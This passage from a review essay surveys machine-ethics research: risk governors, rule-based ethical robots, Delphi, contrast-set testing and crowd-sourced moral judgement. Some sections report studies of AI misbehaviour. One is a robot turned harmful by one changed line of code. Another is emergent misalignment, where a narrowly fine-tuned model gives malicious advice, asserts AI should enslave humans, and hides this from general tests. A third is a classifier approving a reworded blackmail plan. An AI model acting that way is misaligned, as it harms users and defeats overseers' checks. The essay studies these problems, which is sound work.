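As the model becomes less certain, *U* rises and *V* falls. Since *m* lies between 0 and ½, the two terms together add only 0.05 to 0.10 to the risk.

| *p* | *U* | *V* | Added by the last two terms | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.052 | 0.112 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.068 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.068 | 0.488 |
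| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.052 | 0.592 |

The highest risk possible under this formula is 0.65, but the reported scores reach about 0.67. The software therefore probably used the other common definition of variance, which divides by one less than the number of values. That doubles *V*, and the last two terms then add 0.075 to 0.10. Under either definition, risk always rises with *p*, so a threshold on risk does the same job as a threshold on *p* alone. With a risk threshold of 0.40, for instance, the arm stops exactly when *p* is at least 50%. (These calculations are not in the paper.)

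The governor's safety therefore depends entirely on how well the model estimates *p*. The model classified 2,039 of 2,782 validation items correctly (73%), whereas labelling everything acceptable would have scored 54%. It missed 419 of the 1,285 wrongful items (33%) and flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones (22%). Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut call the governor a conservative safety filter, but a conservative filter should miss fewer bad actions, even if it raises more false alarms. Lowering the threshold would reduce the misses at the expense of more false alarms.

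The model also became overconfident. Its training loss fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05, while its validation loss rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75. A model that always answered "50%" would have a loss of 0.69. When validation loss is this high but accuracy is reasonable, the model is usually nearly certain of many of its wrong answers. Its uncertainty is then a poor indicator of its mistakes, however much weight the formula gives it.

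The risk scores form two clusters, at about 0.10–0.15 and 0.65–0.70, which Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut interpret as routine and dangerous tasks. But if the software used the second definition of variance, scores can only range from 0.10 to 0.70. An overconfident model would produce clusters near those limits even if it put many tasks in the wrong cluster.

These tests did not use a physical arm. The validation items came from ETHICS, which describes everyday human conduct, and the robot scenarios were simulated task descriptions that varied in how close a person was and how hazardous the operation was. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut leave large-scale tests on real robots, and input from cameras and proximity sensors, to future work. They call the system neuro-symbolic, but the only explicit rule in its published algorithm is the threshold.

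### Physical robots with hand-written ethics

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, had robots predict the consequences of their actions. Before it acts, the robot simulates itself, its surroundings and the others nearby, then checks each predicted outcome against rules that people have written. *Could we make a moral machine?* (Winfield, 2016) describes a trial in which a blue robot keeps a red one from reaching danger. In another trial, two other robots are in danger, and the blue robot wavers between them but can save both. Winfield concluded that a robot does not need to be sentient to be ethical.

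Hand-written rules make it easier to check what a robot will do. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) built an executable model of this kind of system and verified that it chooses actions that keep people from harm whenever it can. The proof covers the model, not a robot's sensors or motors. It also assumes that someone has already decided whose safety comes first.

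*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, describes HERA, a software library that applies several ethical principles to the same case. In one example, a care robot could get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. His false belief has a value of −1 and his health +5, so the utilitarian principle permits the lie and forbids honesty. The principle of double effect, which allows harm as a side effect but not as a means, forbids the lie because deceiving him is the means of getting him to exercise. A third principle rules out an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in some. It permits both lying and honesty, since lying is worse for truth but better for his health.

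Lindner and colleagues put HERA into a physical robot called IMMANUEL, which discusses dilemmas and explains its verdicts. When HERA's principles disagree, a robot can hesitate and ask a person. People have to write the actions, causes, intentions and values into each model. HERA can revise its estimates of what people value from their praise or disapproval, but Lindner and colleagues illustrate this only with a calculation.

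### Making a helpful robot harmful

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how easily a programmer could turn such a robot against the person it helps. They used two Nao robots, one of which played a human. The "human" had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other robot, the assistant, had this information and could go to either button, point to either one, or do nothing.

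About once a second, the assistant predicted where it and the human would end up after each of these five actions. It scored each outcome between 0 and 1 based on the human's distance from the wrong button, from about 0.08 if the human was on it to nearly 1 if the human was well away from it. The assistant therefore pointed out the right button when the human headed for the wrong one, and otherwise did not interfere.

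Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code:

- When the line used the assistant's own distance from the wrong button, the assistant became competitive and went to the correct button itself, whatever the human was doing.
- When the line put a minus sign in front of the human's value, the assistant became aggressive. If the human headed for the correct button, it pointed to the wrong one. If the human was already making a mistake, it did nothing.

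Although the experiment was simple and the "human" always followed the assistant's advice, the result does not depend on those details, because a robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will hurt them. Learning the values from dilemmas would not remove the problem, since a programmer could still have the Andersons' robot take the last action on its sorted list, or train a model on reversed labels.

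Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot verify its ethical rules with a secure server and shutting it down if the check failed. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that preventing misuse is beyond engineering and requires regulation and legislation, with people remaining responsible for what robots do.

### Delphi in a robot's body

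In a user study published in February 2026, participants interacted with Delphi through either a humanlike robot or a web page. They rated both versions highly for moral competence and perceived morality. They also considered them trustworthy, but criticised the lack of justifications and were hesitant to rely on such systems in future.

These ratings measure how Delphi's answers seemed to users, who may have rated Delphi highly because it agreed with them. The robot only gave advice, so the study did not test whether Delphi could guide a robot's behaviour. Delphi could do that only if something first noticed a moral problem in the room and described it in words.

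### From written scenes to cameras

The systems differ in where they have run and in how they learn what is happening:

| System | Where it ran | Source of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| The Andersons' robots | Physical robot, and later also a simulation | Information entered in advance and sensor readings |
| Agents by Dargasz, Chaput and Alcaraz | Simulations | The simulator |
| Robot-arm governor | Text descriptions | The person who writes the description |
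| Vanderelst and Winfield's assistant | Physical robots | Overhead cameras that track markers on the robots |
| HERA | Physical robot that discusses dilemmas | A model written by hand |
| Delphi user study | Humanlike robot and web page | The user |

Researchers simplified perception even in the physical experiments. Vanderelst and Winfield put helmets with reflective beads on their robots so that four overhead cameras could locate them, and told the assistant which button was correct.

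Recent work on household norms suggests that even a written description leaves much to infer. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could use social norms to interpret ambiguous requests. For example, if one spatula is clean and the others are dirty, someone who asks for "the spatula" while cooking wants the clean one, but someone who asks while cleaning probably wants a dirty one. Abrams and colleagues generated 9,000 such scenes from 51 that they had checked with human participants.

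GPT-4.1, the best of the 12 models tested, chose the expected object in 57% of scenes when given only the description. Adding a precise formal version of the scene raised this to 60%, and also adding a list of the norms raised it to 99.6%. The model could apply the norms when they were listed, which supports the hybrid approach of writing some rules explicitly. These models are now outdated, and newer ones may need less help.

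The 57% is also less of a failure than it seems, because people often disagreed with the expected answer too. In the 51 checked scenes, participants chose only the expected object in about half the responses and chose it with others in another third. When a scene is ambiguous even to people, a robot might do better to ask which object the speaker wants.

All the scenes were text, and Abrams and colleagues note that they did not test perceptual cues. Their descriptions already identify a spatula as dirty, or as communal or the speaker's. A camera might show the dirt but not who owns the spatula, so a robot that has to respect ownership would need to remember who brought it or ask.

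## How can a training set teach the wrong lesson, and how can the error be found?

A robot with perfect perception could still act badly if its training set taught it the wrong lesson. This can happen in four ways. Several rules may fit the same cases, and the system may learn the wrong one. The labels may reflect the biases of the people who supplied them. The system may respond to wording or format instead of the morally relevant feature. Training on one subject may also change the system's behaviour in others. Accuracy on held-out cases can stay high despite these errors, because those cases usually have the same gaps, biases and phrasing as the training set and do not cover other subjects.

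### When several rules fit the same cases

The six driving cases fit at least three rules that disagree about whether to swerve for a pedestrian. Much larger training sets can have the same problem. A model trained on Moral Stories could learn to check each action against the story's norm, or to ignore the norm and judge the action by what most people think. Both methods reproduce the labels, because the norm and popular opinion agree.

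Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022), in *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority*, told the two methods apart by reversing the norms. For example, they turned "Fat shaming is mean" into "It's good to fat shame" and swapped the labels of the two actions. They trained seven language models on the original norms and actions. The models correctly classified 78% to 94% of new examples with original norms, but only 19% to 46% of examples with reversed norms. Guessing would get 50%.

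One of these models, BERT-large, scored 82.6% on the original norms and 19.4% on the reversed ones. If its verdicts had not depended at all on whether the norm approved or condemned the behaviour, they would have been the same both times, and its second score would have been 17.4%. BERT-large had therefore learned almost nothing about following the stated norm, despite its high score on the original test.

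Whether this is the wrong lesson depends on the robot's job. A robot in a care home should follow an unusual local rule about where to leave shoes, but it should not mock overweight people, even if somebody tells it that this is good. A robot cannot learn this distinction from the original stories, because they contain no norms that most people reject.

Adding cases on which the two methods disagree largely solved the problem. Kiehne and colleagues trained the models on the original norms, the reversed norms and a third version in which both actions were acceptable. ALBERT, the most accurate model, then scored 90.8% on the original norms and 88.1% on the reversed ones, compared with 94.2% and 45.5% when trained on the original norms alone. But a model that follows any norm it receives has no protection against false testimony, which Olson and Forbus tried to guard against with moral axioms.

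### When labels carry the raters' biases

A program can also learn its labels exactly and still go wrong, as Delphi did when it absorbed prejudices about poor and homeless people. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) report what they regard as another case of biased human feedback. They trained a program to decide whether a self-driving car should stay on course, swerve left or swerve right when braking cannot prevent a collision. Each of their 200 scenarios is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, its number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction.

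A codebook gives the correct answer to each scenario under a utilitarian standard, which is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians. The agent learned from human judgments instead of these answers. Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied the relevant ethical theories, compared pairs of outcomes and chose the one they considered more ethical. A second program, the reward model, learned to score actions so that the scores would predict these choices. It converts the difference between two scores into a probability with the same formula that Kim and colleagues used for crash choices. If two actions' scores differ by 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will choose the higher-scoring one. The agent then learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward weighted 70% on these scores and 30% on fixed safety constraints.

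After two million steps, the agent's choices matched the codebook in 42.5% of the 40 test scenarios. When Mbrice and colleagues removed the human preferences and trained the agent directly on the simulated environment's reward, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They concluded that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people. Psychologists have found that people often judge harm caused by an action more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, a tendency called omission bias. On this reading, the agent accurately learned how people make moral choices, even though those choices depart from philosophers' definitions of ethics.

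The distribution of answers suggests a different explanation:

| How the agent chooses | Agreement with the codebook |
|---|---|
| Always swerves right | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Always stays on course | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Always swerves left | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Never swerves left, but is otherwise perfect | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Trained on human preferences | 42.5% of 40 test scenarios |
| Trained without human preferences | 90.3% at its peak |

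An agent that always swerved left regardless of the scenario would score about 50%, which is better than the agent trained on human preferences. The trained agent never swerved left in the 200 scenarios, but it did swerve right. A preference for inaction would explain why an agent stays on course too often, but not why it swerves in only one direction.

The agent may even have learned to avoid casualties fairly well. If the 40 test scenarios have the same mix of answers as the full set, swerving left is correct in 20 of them, and the agent got all 20 wrong because it never swerved left. Its score of 42.5% amounts to 17 correct answers, so it must have been right in 17 of the other 20 scenarios, or 85%. (This calculation is not in the paper, and the exact figure depends on the mix.) Mbrice and colleagues report that the agent departed from minimising casualties in about half of the scenarios,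 which is also the share in which swerving left was correct.

Self-sacrifice is not a convincing explanation either. The codebook counts only pedestrians, so an agent that endangered its passengers to spare pedestrians would usually agree with the codebook. A count of how often the two raters chose self-sacrifice or inaction would be the most direct evidence, but the paper infers their preferences from the agent's behaviour.

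The raters may have had a reason to dislike left swerves, such as the risk of oncoming traffic. Or the reward model may have given left swerves low scores by accident, because it learned from only two people's choices. Mbrice and colleagues observe that the learned reward levelled off while the agent's true performance kept falling. They attribute this to overfitting to noise in the preferences, which would mean that the agent had not faithfully learned a human value.

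To rule out a fault in the software, they trained the agent on a second standard, which they call Kantian and which requires the car to stay on course in all 200 scenarios. The agent learned this reliably, but an agent unable to swerve left would also pass this check. A better check would be to have a program compare the outcomes according to the codebook, then train the agent on those comparisons through the same reward model. If the agent then began to swerve left, the raters' choices would be the likely cause of the original failure. If it still didn't, the training method would probably be at fault.

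The Kantian standard is another case where several rules fit the same labels. An agent could satisfy it by never using people as a means, or just by never turning the wheel. The two rules differ when the car could swerve into an empty lane without hurting anyone. The codebook still requires the car to stay on course, even if it then hits someone, whereas the paper's own formula for Kantian penalties would allow the swerve.

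### When wording replaces the moral feature

Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, writing for the Carnegie Council, collected some of Delphi's odder outputs. Delphi labeled spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children "reasonable", and spending $15,000 or $15 million "okay". It labeled the spending "wasteful" only at $15 billion. An early version also labeled it immoral to violently mash potatoes to feed one's children. "Violently" usually appears in descriptions of bad conduct, so a model can label most descriptions containing the word correctly without using information about whether anyone gets hurt.

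The potatoes are the clearer example, since the amount of money spent on presents is at least somewhat relevant to whether the spending is wasteful. But users found many of these errors by searching for them, so the errors don't show how often Delphi made such mistakes.

To measure this kind of error, Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, wrote a contrast set for Moral Stories. A contrast set is a set of existing test cases with small edits that show what a model's verdict depends on. Fitzgerald started with the first 333 entries and tested a replica of Emelin and colleagues' classifier. The original classifier's accuracy was 99.8%, and the replica's was 99.6% on unedited stories.

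| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,000 | 99.6% |
| Replace the norm with an irrelevant or misleading one | No | 333 | 98.2% |
| Change names or genders | No | 324 | 100% |
| Add wording that praises or condemns the action | No | 328 | 71.6% |
| Change what happens, sometimes by only three to five words | Yes | 188 | 51.6% |

The last result, 51.6%, means that the classifier detected about half of the edits. It doesn't indicate guessing, because the edits reverse the correct answer and a classifier that missed all of them would score close to 0%. It did worst when Fitzgerald changed only an object, with 6 correct answers out of 23. In one of these stories, a child gives classmates cigarettes as presents. Fitzgerald changed the cigarettes to candy cigarettes, which have nothing to do with the norm against pressuring people to start smoking.

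Praise and blame in the wording had the opposite effect, changing verdicts that should have stayed the same. If a sentence stated that Sam "behaves morally" by shooting a man over a parking space, the classifier might accept the shooting. The classifier was right on 77% of stories with such direct comments and 59% of stories that only hinted at approval or disapproval, but some of those hints may have changed the facts. For example, Fitzgerald acknowledges that describing discarded clothes as ones "that could have gone to impoverished children" suggests they could easily have been donated.

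This weakness matters when a robot's own software describes its plans to a moral classifier. Fitzgerald imagines a system that describes blackmailing a politician as helping him rethink his policies to improve his life. Such a system could get a harmful plan approved by changing only the description.

The study has two limitations. One person wrote the edits and decided the new labels, so some of the answers counted as classifier errors may be reasonable. The classifier's input also included a sentence describing each action's consequences, which often reveals whether the action was good. Fitzgerald notes that accuracy on this dataset is only 84% when a model is given the action alone. A robot has to judge an action before it has any consequences, so 84% is the more relevant starting point for robots.

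### When a narrow lesson spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones is called emergent misalignment. According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), the rate of misaligned answers on unrelated tasks rose from 0% to about 20%.

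*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The code alone was therefore not responsible, and the model had apparently learned something from the purpose that the examples implied. That purpose was instruction when the user had asked for flawed code, but sabotage when the user wanted working code and was given flawed code without being told.

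A model can learn more than its examples require partly because, once again, two rules fit the same data. A training set of bad financial advice fits both "give bad financial advice" and "behave badly". In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo et al. (2026) found that the general lesson fits the training data better than the narrow one and withstands small changes to the model better. To teach only the narrow lesson, they had to add a penalty for departing from the original model's answers.

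*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the general lesson to a pattern of internal activity, a "persona", that is present in the model before the harmful training begins. Harmful training made 27.7% of answers misaligned, but removing the pattern throughout training reduced this to 0%. Adding the pattern to a model that had no harmful training also produced misaligned answers, up to 45.4% at the highest strength. Together, these results are good evidence that the pattern causes the behaviour. The paper also reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the problem worse.

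Researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment in other models and with other kinds of training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports it after reinforcement learning too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the share of its answers that were misaligned from 0% to 40.7%.

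But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found emergent misalignment consistently in only two of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. It appeared late in training, when the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping earlier. In most of the experiments in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), however, misalignment rose as the model fitted its training data more closely, and changing the learning schedule did not greatly reduce misalignment unless the model also learned the task less well. The two teams used different models and data, so stopping early may work in some cases and not in others.

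Zhang and colleagues also trained models on people's online answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted caused some, so bad content cannot be the whole explanation. Further training of any kind may weaken a model's earlier safety training, so a fair experiment needs a comparison model trained on good answers to the same questions.

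Good behaviour can spread as well. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports this effect in a model that had learned to be helpful but not to avoid harm. Researchers trained the model to respond well in just two areas, harassment and illegal activity, following a written set of principles. It then also behaved more safely in areas that they had removed from the training data. This happened with each of four sets of principles, three of which came from duty-based ethics, consequentialism and virtue ethics.

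A system like GenEth is not at risk from this kind of spreading, because its principle only compares actions on the duties it was given and has no other behaviour to change. A robot controlled by a general language model could be at risk. The harmful training data in these experiments was code and advice, so the results do not show how training on wrongly labelled moral dilemmas would affect a model. The result with the security course suggests that reasons may matter. If a care robot learns that lying to a resident is correct in one case, without learning why, it might draw a broader conclusion about lying than the ethicist intended.

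To find this kind of error, testers have to ask about subjects outside the training set, but such general questions may not be enough. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes earlier research in which adding good data, or training on good data afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests, but it returned when prompts resembled the original training examples. Testers therefore need both kinds of prompt. Inspecting the data beforehand does not guarantee safety either, since even the most upvoted chemistry answers caused some misalignment in experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

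### Testing with pairs that differ in one detail

Contrast pairs are the simplest way to find out what a verdict depends on. A tester takes one case and changes a single detail. The verdict should change if the detail matters morally and stay the same otherwise. A test needs both relevant and irrelevant edits, since a system that always gives the same verdict would pass a test that uses only irrelevant ones.

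The same method works for systems that do not use language. In the crash scenarios, a tester could swap everything on the left with everything on the right. A sound agent would also swap its answers, so an agent that never swerves left would fail whenever the correct answer was to swerve left. Guarini used a similar symmetry in training, with swapped versions of the Jack and Jill cases.

Language models need an additional check because they may give different answers when asked the same question twice. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured this inconsistency before interpreting their results. They asked four language models who was at fault in 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. When they repeated a question unchanged, the models gave a different verdict in 4% to 13% of cases. Trivial edits, such as changing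 the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range, so these models were not very sensitive to irrelevant details.

The verdicts were much more sensitive to who told the story. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the dilemmas in a neutral first-person or third-person style, 24.3% of verdicts changed. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited dilemmas and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. Some of these changes may still be reasonable, because the way a person tells their own story reveals something, and a neutral version removes that evidence.

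The format of the question mattered most. Even when two formats both asked for a verdict from a fixed list, the verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time. The test sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, including that everyone or no one was at fault, so it probably had a larger share of difficult cases than the forum usually does. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more stable. Still, a robot designer who changes only the wording of an internal prompt could change how the robot judges people.

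Contrast pairs can reveal a wrong cue, a missing exception or a left-right bias. But they can find only the errors that somebody thinks to test for, and the person who writes the edits may share the labellers' biases. Each pair also starts from a short, clear description, so it does not test whether a system can pick out what matters from everything else going on.

### Hiding the moral feature among other details

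Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested the ability to pick out what matters morally in a situation. They argue that ordinary test cases already do much of this for the test-taker, because whoever writes a short dilemma leaves out most of the irrelevant details. A person who finds someone injured in the street notices the injury at once and ignores the day of the week.

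Six language models and a group of non-experts did the same five tasks for each case: identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. Members of the public then compared pairs of responses and chose the better one for each task. The first experiment used 12 cases from published research, including some from Moral Stories, and 590 people judged the responses. Four of the six models were significantly better than the non-experts at identifying relevant features, and none was significantly worse at any task.

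For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 unpublished cases. They removed morally loaded language and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. This time, 586 people judged the responses. No model was significantly better than the non-experts at identifying relevant features, and three were significantly worse:

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Better | No clear difference |
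| GPT-o1 | Better | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | Better | Worse |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Better | Worse |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | Worse |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The differences were modest. Kilov and colleagues used the same kind of formula as the crash study's reward model, so their scores convert into the probability that a judge prefers one response to another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about a 53% chance of beating the non-experts on the published cases and about 41% on the new ones. Once a feature had been identified, the models did about as well as people at explaining why it mattered and reaching a conclusion. Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than the non-experts at recognising what further information it needed.

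The study supports the suspicion that familiar test cases overstate language models' ability, but it does not isolate the reason. The models did worse on the second set of cases, which they had not seen during training and whose morally relevant features were less obvious. Either difference, or both, may explain the drop. Researchers could separate these explanations by writing new cases in two versions, one with the relevant features highlighted and one with them hard to spot.

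The comparison with people also needs care. Kilov and colleagues chose the best of several human responses to each case but used each model's first response, which favours the people. Judges may have reacted to writing style as well as moral insight. In the second experiment, professional philosophers did no better than the non-experts on any task. This could mean that philosophical training helps little with everyday dilemmas, or that members of the public cannot easily recognise expert analysis. If the second explanation is right, the method might also miss real improvements in models.

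All six models are now outdated, so the scores do not describe current systems. The test is still useful for care robots, which will receive a stream of mostly irrelevant observations instead of a clearly stated dilemma. But it is a written test that prompts the system to look for a moral problem, while a robot fetching a drink has to detect one without a prompt.

### Learning a rule from other people's reactions

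In an interactive test, researchers put the system among others and observe what it does. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated world in which a newcomer joins five to nine others in places such as a café or a clothes shop. The newcomer has a task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and the community has a hidden norm, for instance that people must use a particular door or the queue must bend a certain way. Anyone can break the norm, but a red cross then appears on that person for everyone to see.

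The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a language model cannot rely on customs described in its training data. The newcomer has 200 steps to observe the others, act and write down the norm it has inferred. It then gets new tasks in the same place and in an unfamiliar one, but can no longer revise its answer. It succeeds only if it completes the task without violating the norm. The shortest route in each test breaks the norm, so the newcomer cannot succeed just by being efficient.

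Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 55.3% of tests in the familiar place and 51.3% in the unfamiliar one. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0% and 40.7%. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm in advance, its success rate in the familiar place rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than following it. This weakness would not have shown up in a written test that supplies the norm, or in a score for completing the task, since Claude Opus 5 achieved 95.7% of its goals.

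People reached 88%, but this figure uses the best result for each norm rather than an average. Fifty participants each attempted two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. The figure shows that the tests are solvable, but it probably overstates how well a typical person would do.

Li and colleagues recorded the newcomer's beliefs, so they could also see how it went wrong. The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from other people's, and almost nothing from watching people behave correctly. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that nobody was allowed to go near members of another group. It then saw others make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but it revised the belief only after it was penalized itself. A care robot that learned this way would have to offend residents before it understood their customs.

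The researchers also checked whether the model was only copying what others did. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave everyone else an extra habit unrelated to the norm. The model never treated this habit as the norm, and its success rate stayed at 100% for six of the eight norms. Copying the others and following the norm had previously led to the same behaviour, so this is a contrast test in an interactive setting.

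Training on similar problems helped only a little. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on some norms and tested it on others of the same type, its success rate rose from 0% to 13.7% at best, and it still hardly learned from other people's behaviour. A larger model might benefit more, and models released since these tests may do better without special training.

Real communities are harder to learn from than NormGym, where the norms never change, every violation gets an immediate and visible penalty, and the other people follow a script. A resident in a care home may say nothing when a robot offends them, or complain to a nurse the next day. Counting violations would also miss norm avoidance of the kind the simulated taxi learned. Because the norms are arbitrary, a high score does not show that a system can tell a harmless custom from a cruel one. A robot could learn to send the weakest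 resident to the back of the queue as quickly as it learned where to queue, if the other residents penalised anyone who did not.

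## Are people's judgements the right standard for a robot?

If a community's norm is to send the weakest resident to the back of the queue, a robot that learns to do so has learned the norm correctly. More data could not correct the robot's behaviour, because the norm itself is wrong. Every system trained on dilemmas uses some group's judgements as its standard, so its designers need a reason to trust those judgements.

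### The case for learning from judgements

Jiang and colleagues take their reason for using people's judgements from Rawls's 1951 procedure. In this procedure, a philosopher looks for patterns shared by many people's verdicts, which filters out personal quirks. The philosopher then states these patterns as general principles, which Rawls called "explications", and applies them to new situations. Rawls meant this as a thought experiment, but cognitive scientists began to try it in small laboratory studies about 50 years later.

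The procedure suits designers who doubt their own moral authority. People have not agreed on the general principles of morality, and Jiang and colleagues think scientists should not choose those principles for everyone else. The procedure also leaves society the large choice of whose verdicts to use, since designers could train one model on verdicts from a single country and another on verdicts from the whole world.

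Jiang and colleagues also argue that the procedure is useful whether or not moral truths exist. If they don't, the shared patterns reflect fairly well the morality people have constructed. If they do, combining many judgements may bring us closer to those truths, just as the average of many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar can be more accurate than one person's guess.

The Andersons trust only ethicists' judgements, and only where the ethicists agree. In their part of *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), they recommend keeping people in charge of decisions where the ethics is not settled. This standard is easier to defend, but it limits what the robot may do alone, for instance when a patient refuses treatment, the subject on which GenEth's ethicists disagreed most.

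### What most people approve may be wrong

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) use an example much like the marbles to argue the opposite. In a contest to guess an ox's weight, the average of many guesses came very close to the true figure. Those guesses could be checked by weighing the ox, but there is no comparable way to check moral judgements. The average view may simply be a prejudice, such as the anti-Roma views that most people hold in some parts of Europe.

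Even if moral questions do have true answers, a crowd finds them only under certain conditions. Suppose that 101 people judge a case independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time. But if a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and asking more people will only make the error more certain. (The figures are invented.)

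Talat and colleagues add that moral views improve through dissent. Many people once defended slavery, and opinion changed because others argued against it. A model trained on today's verdicts can at best reproduce the views of one population at one time. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority without letting anyone take part in a debate.

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes moral opinion and does not prescribe it. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981 and reports the most common answers by country without endorsing them. They also oppose using Delphi as a moral authority or a source of advice.

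The comparison between Delphi and a survey is only partly convincing. Jiang and colleagues distinguish describing from prescribing by contrasting "people think abandoning babies is bad" with "abandoning babies is bad". Delphi's answers take the second form, whereas a survey reports the first. Delphi's predictions have also served as a standard for what other systems should do. Other researchers used them to steer game-playing agents away from harmful actions, and Jiang and colleagues used them to choose sentences for more caring stories.

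The reply therefore defends Delphi as a research tool, but that defence would not cover a robot that acted on Delphi's verdicts. Jiang and colleagues accept that some principles should override opinion. They tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and noted that this standard excludes the views of anyone who supports slavery.

### Averaging hides a moral choice

Another objection applies even if nobody in the group is prejudiced. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that designers who combine many people's judgements still rely on moral theory, but make their moral choices less visibly, through decisions such as who counts as a stakeholder, how to represent and weigh each person's input, and which procedure to use.

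Their main example shows how much the procedure matters. A content-moderation program must decide whether to remove a news post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War, which shows a naked, injured child. Baum and Slavkovik score both options on three considerations:

| Option | Protecting children | Public access | Historical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | Favourable | Neutral | Unfavourable |
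| Keep the post | Unfavourable | Favourable | Favourable |

If an option needs at least two favourable scores, only keeping the post is permissible. If one unfavourable score rules an option out, neither option is permissible. The same problem arises if the three columns represent three people instead of three considerations. The answer depends on a rule the designer chose, even though everyone's judgement stays the same.

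No procedure for combining people's judgements can satisfy every reasonable demand, either. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can always meet three conditions: the group prefers one option to another if everyone does, its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and no single person always decides the outcome. A designer has to give up at least one of these conditions or restrict the rankings people may submit. The voting model for self-driving cars only seems to avoid this problem, because its designers merge the voters into one model before any vote takes place.

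Some decisions may belong to the individual rather than the group. Baum and Slavkovik draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that individuals should have the final say on certain matters. For example, someone who objects to nudity may want their own phone to block nude images, whatever other people think. A care-home resident could make the same claim about how often a robot reminds them to drink water. Even a large public survey would be the wrong source of labels for that decision.

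Supporters of learning from judgements can fairly reply that every method involves choices like these. A designer who consults one ethicist has also decided whose view counts. Baum and Slavkovik accept this and do not reject combining judgements. They ask designers to state their assumptions, let people challenge them, and be ready to revise them. This is easier with the Andersons' principle, where anyone can trace a clause to its cases, than with Delphi, where the choices are embedded in 1.7 million converted labels.

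### What crash dilemmas leave out

Critics also object that the Moral Machine's scenes require failed brakes, unavoidable deaths and enough time to choose who dies, a combination that is presumably rare. They add that the scenes leave out uncertainty, the question of who is responsible, and the possibility of asking someone.

The rarity of these dilemmas is a weak objection on its own, because ordinary driving contains milder versions of the same conflict. A car that gives a cyclist more room may move closer to oncoming traffic, which shifts some risk from one person to another. A more serious objection is that the dilemmas leave out uncertainty. Suppose staying on course has a 20% chance of killing two pedestrians, and swerving has a 50% chance of killing one passenger. Staying on course leads to 0.4 expected deaths and swerving to 0.5, so the aim of saving more people favours staying, although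 someone who would always save two people over one might tell the car to swerve.

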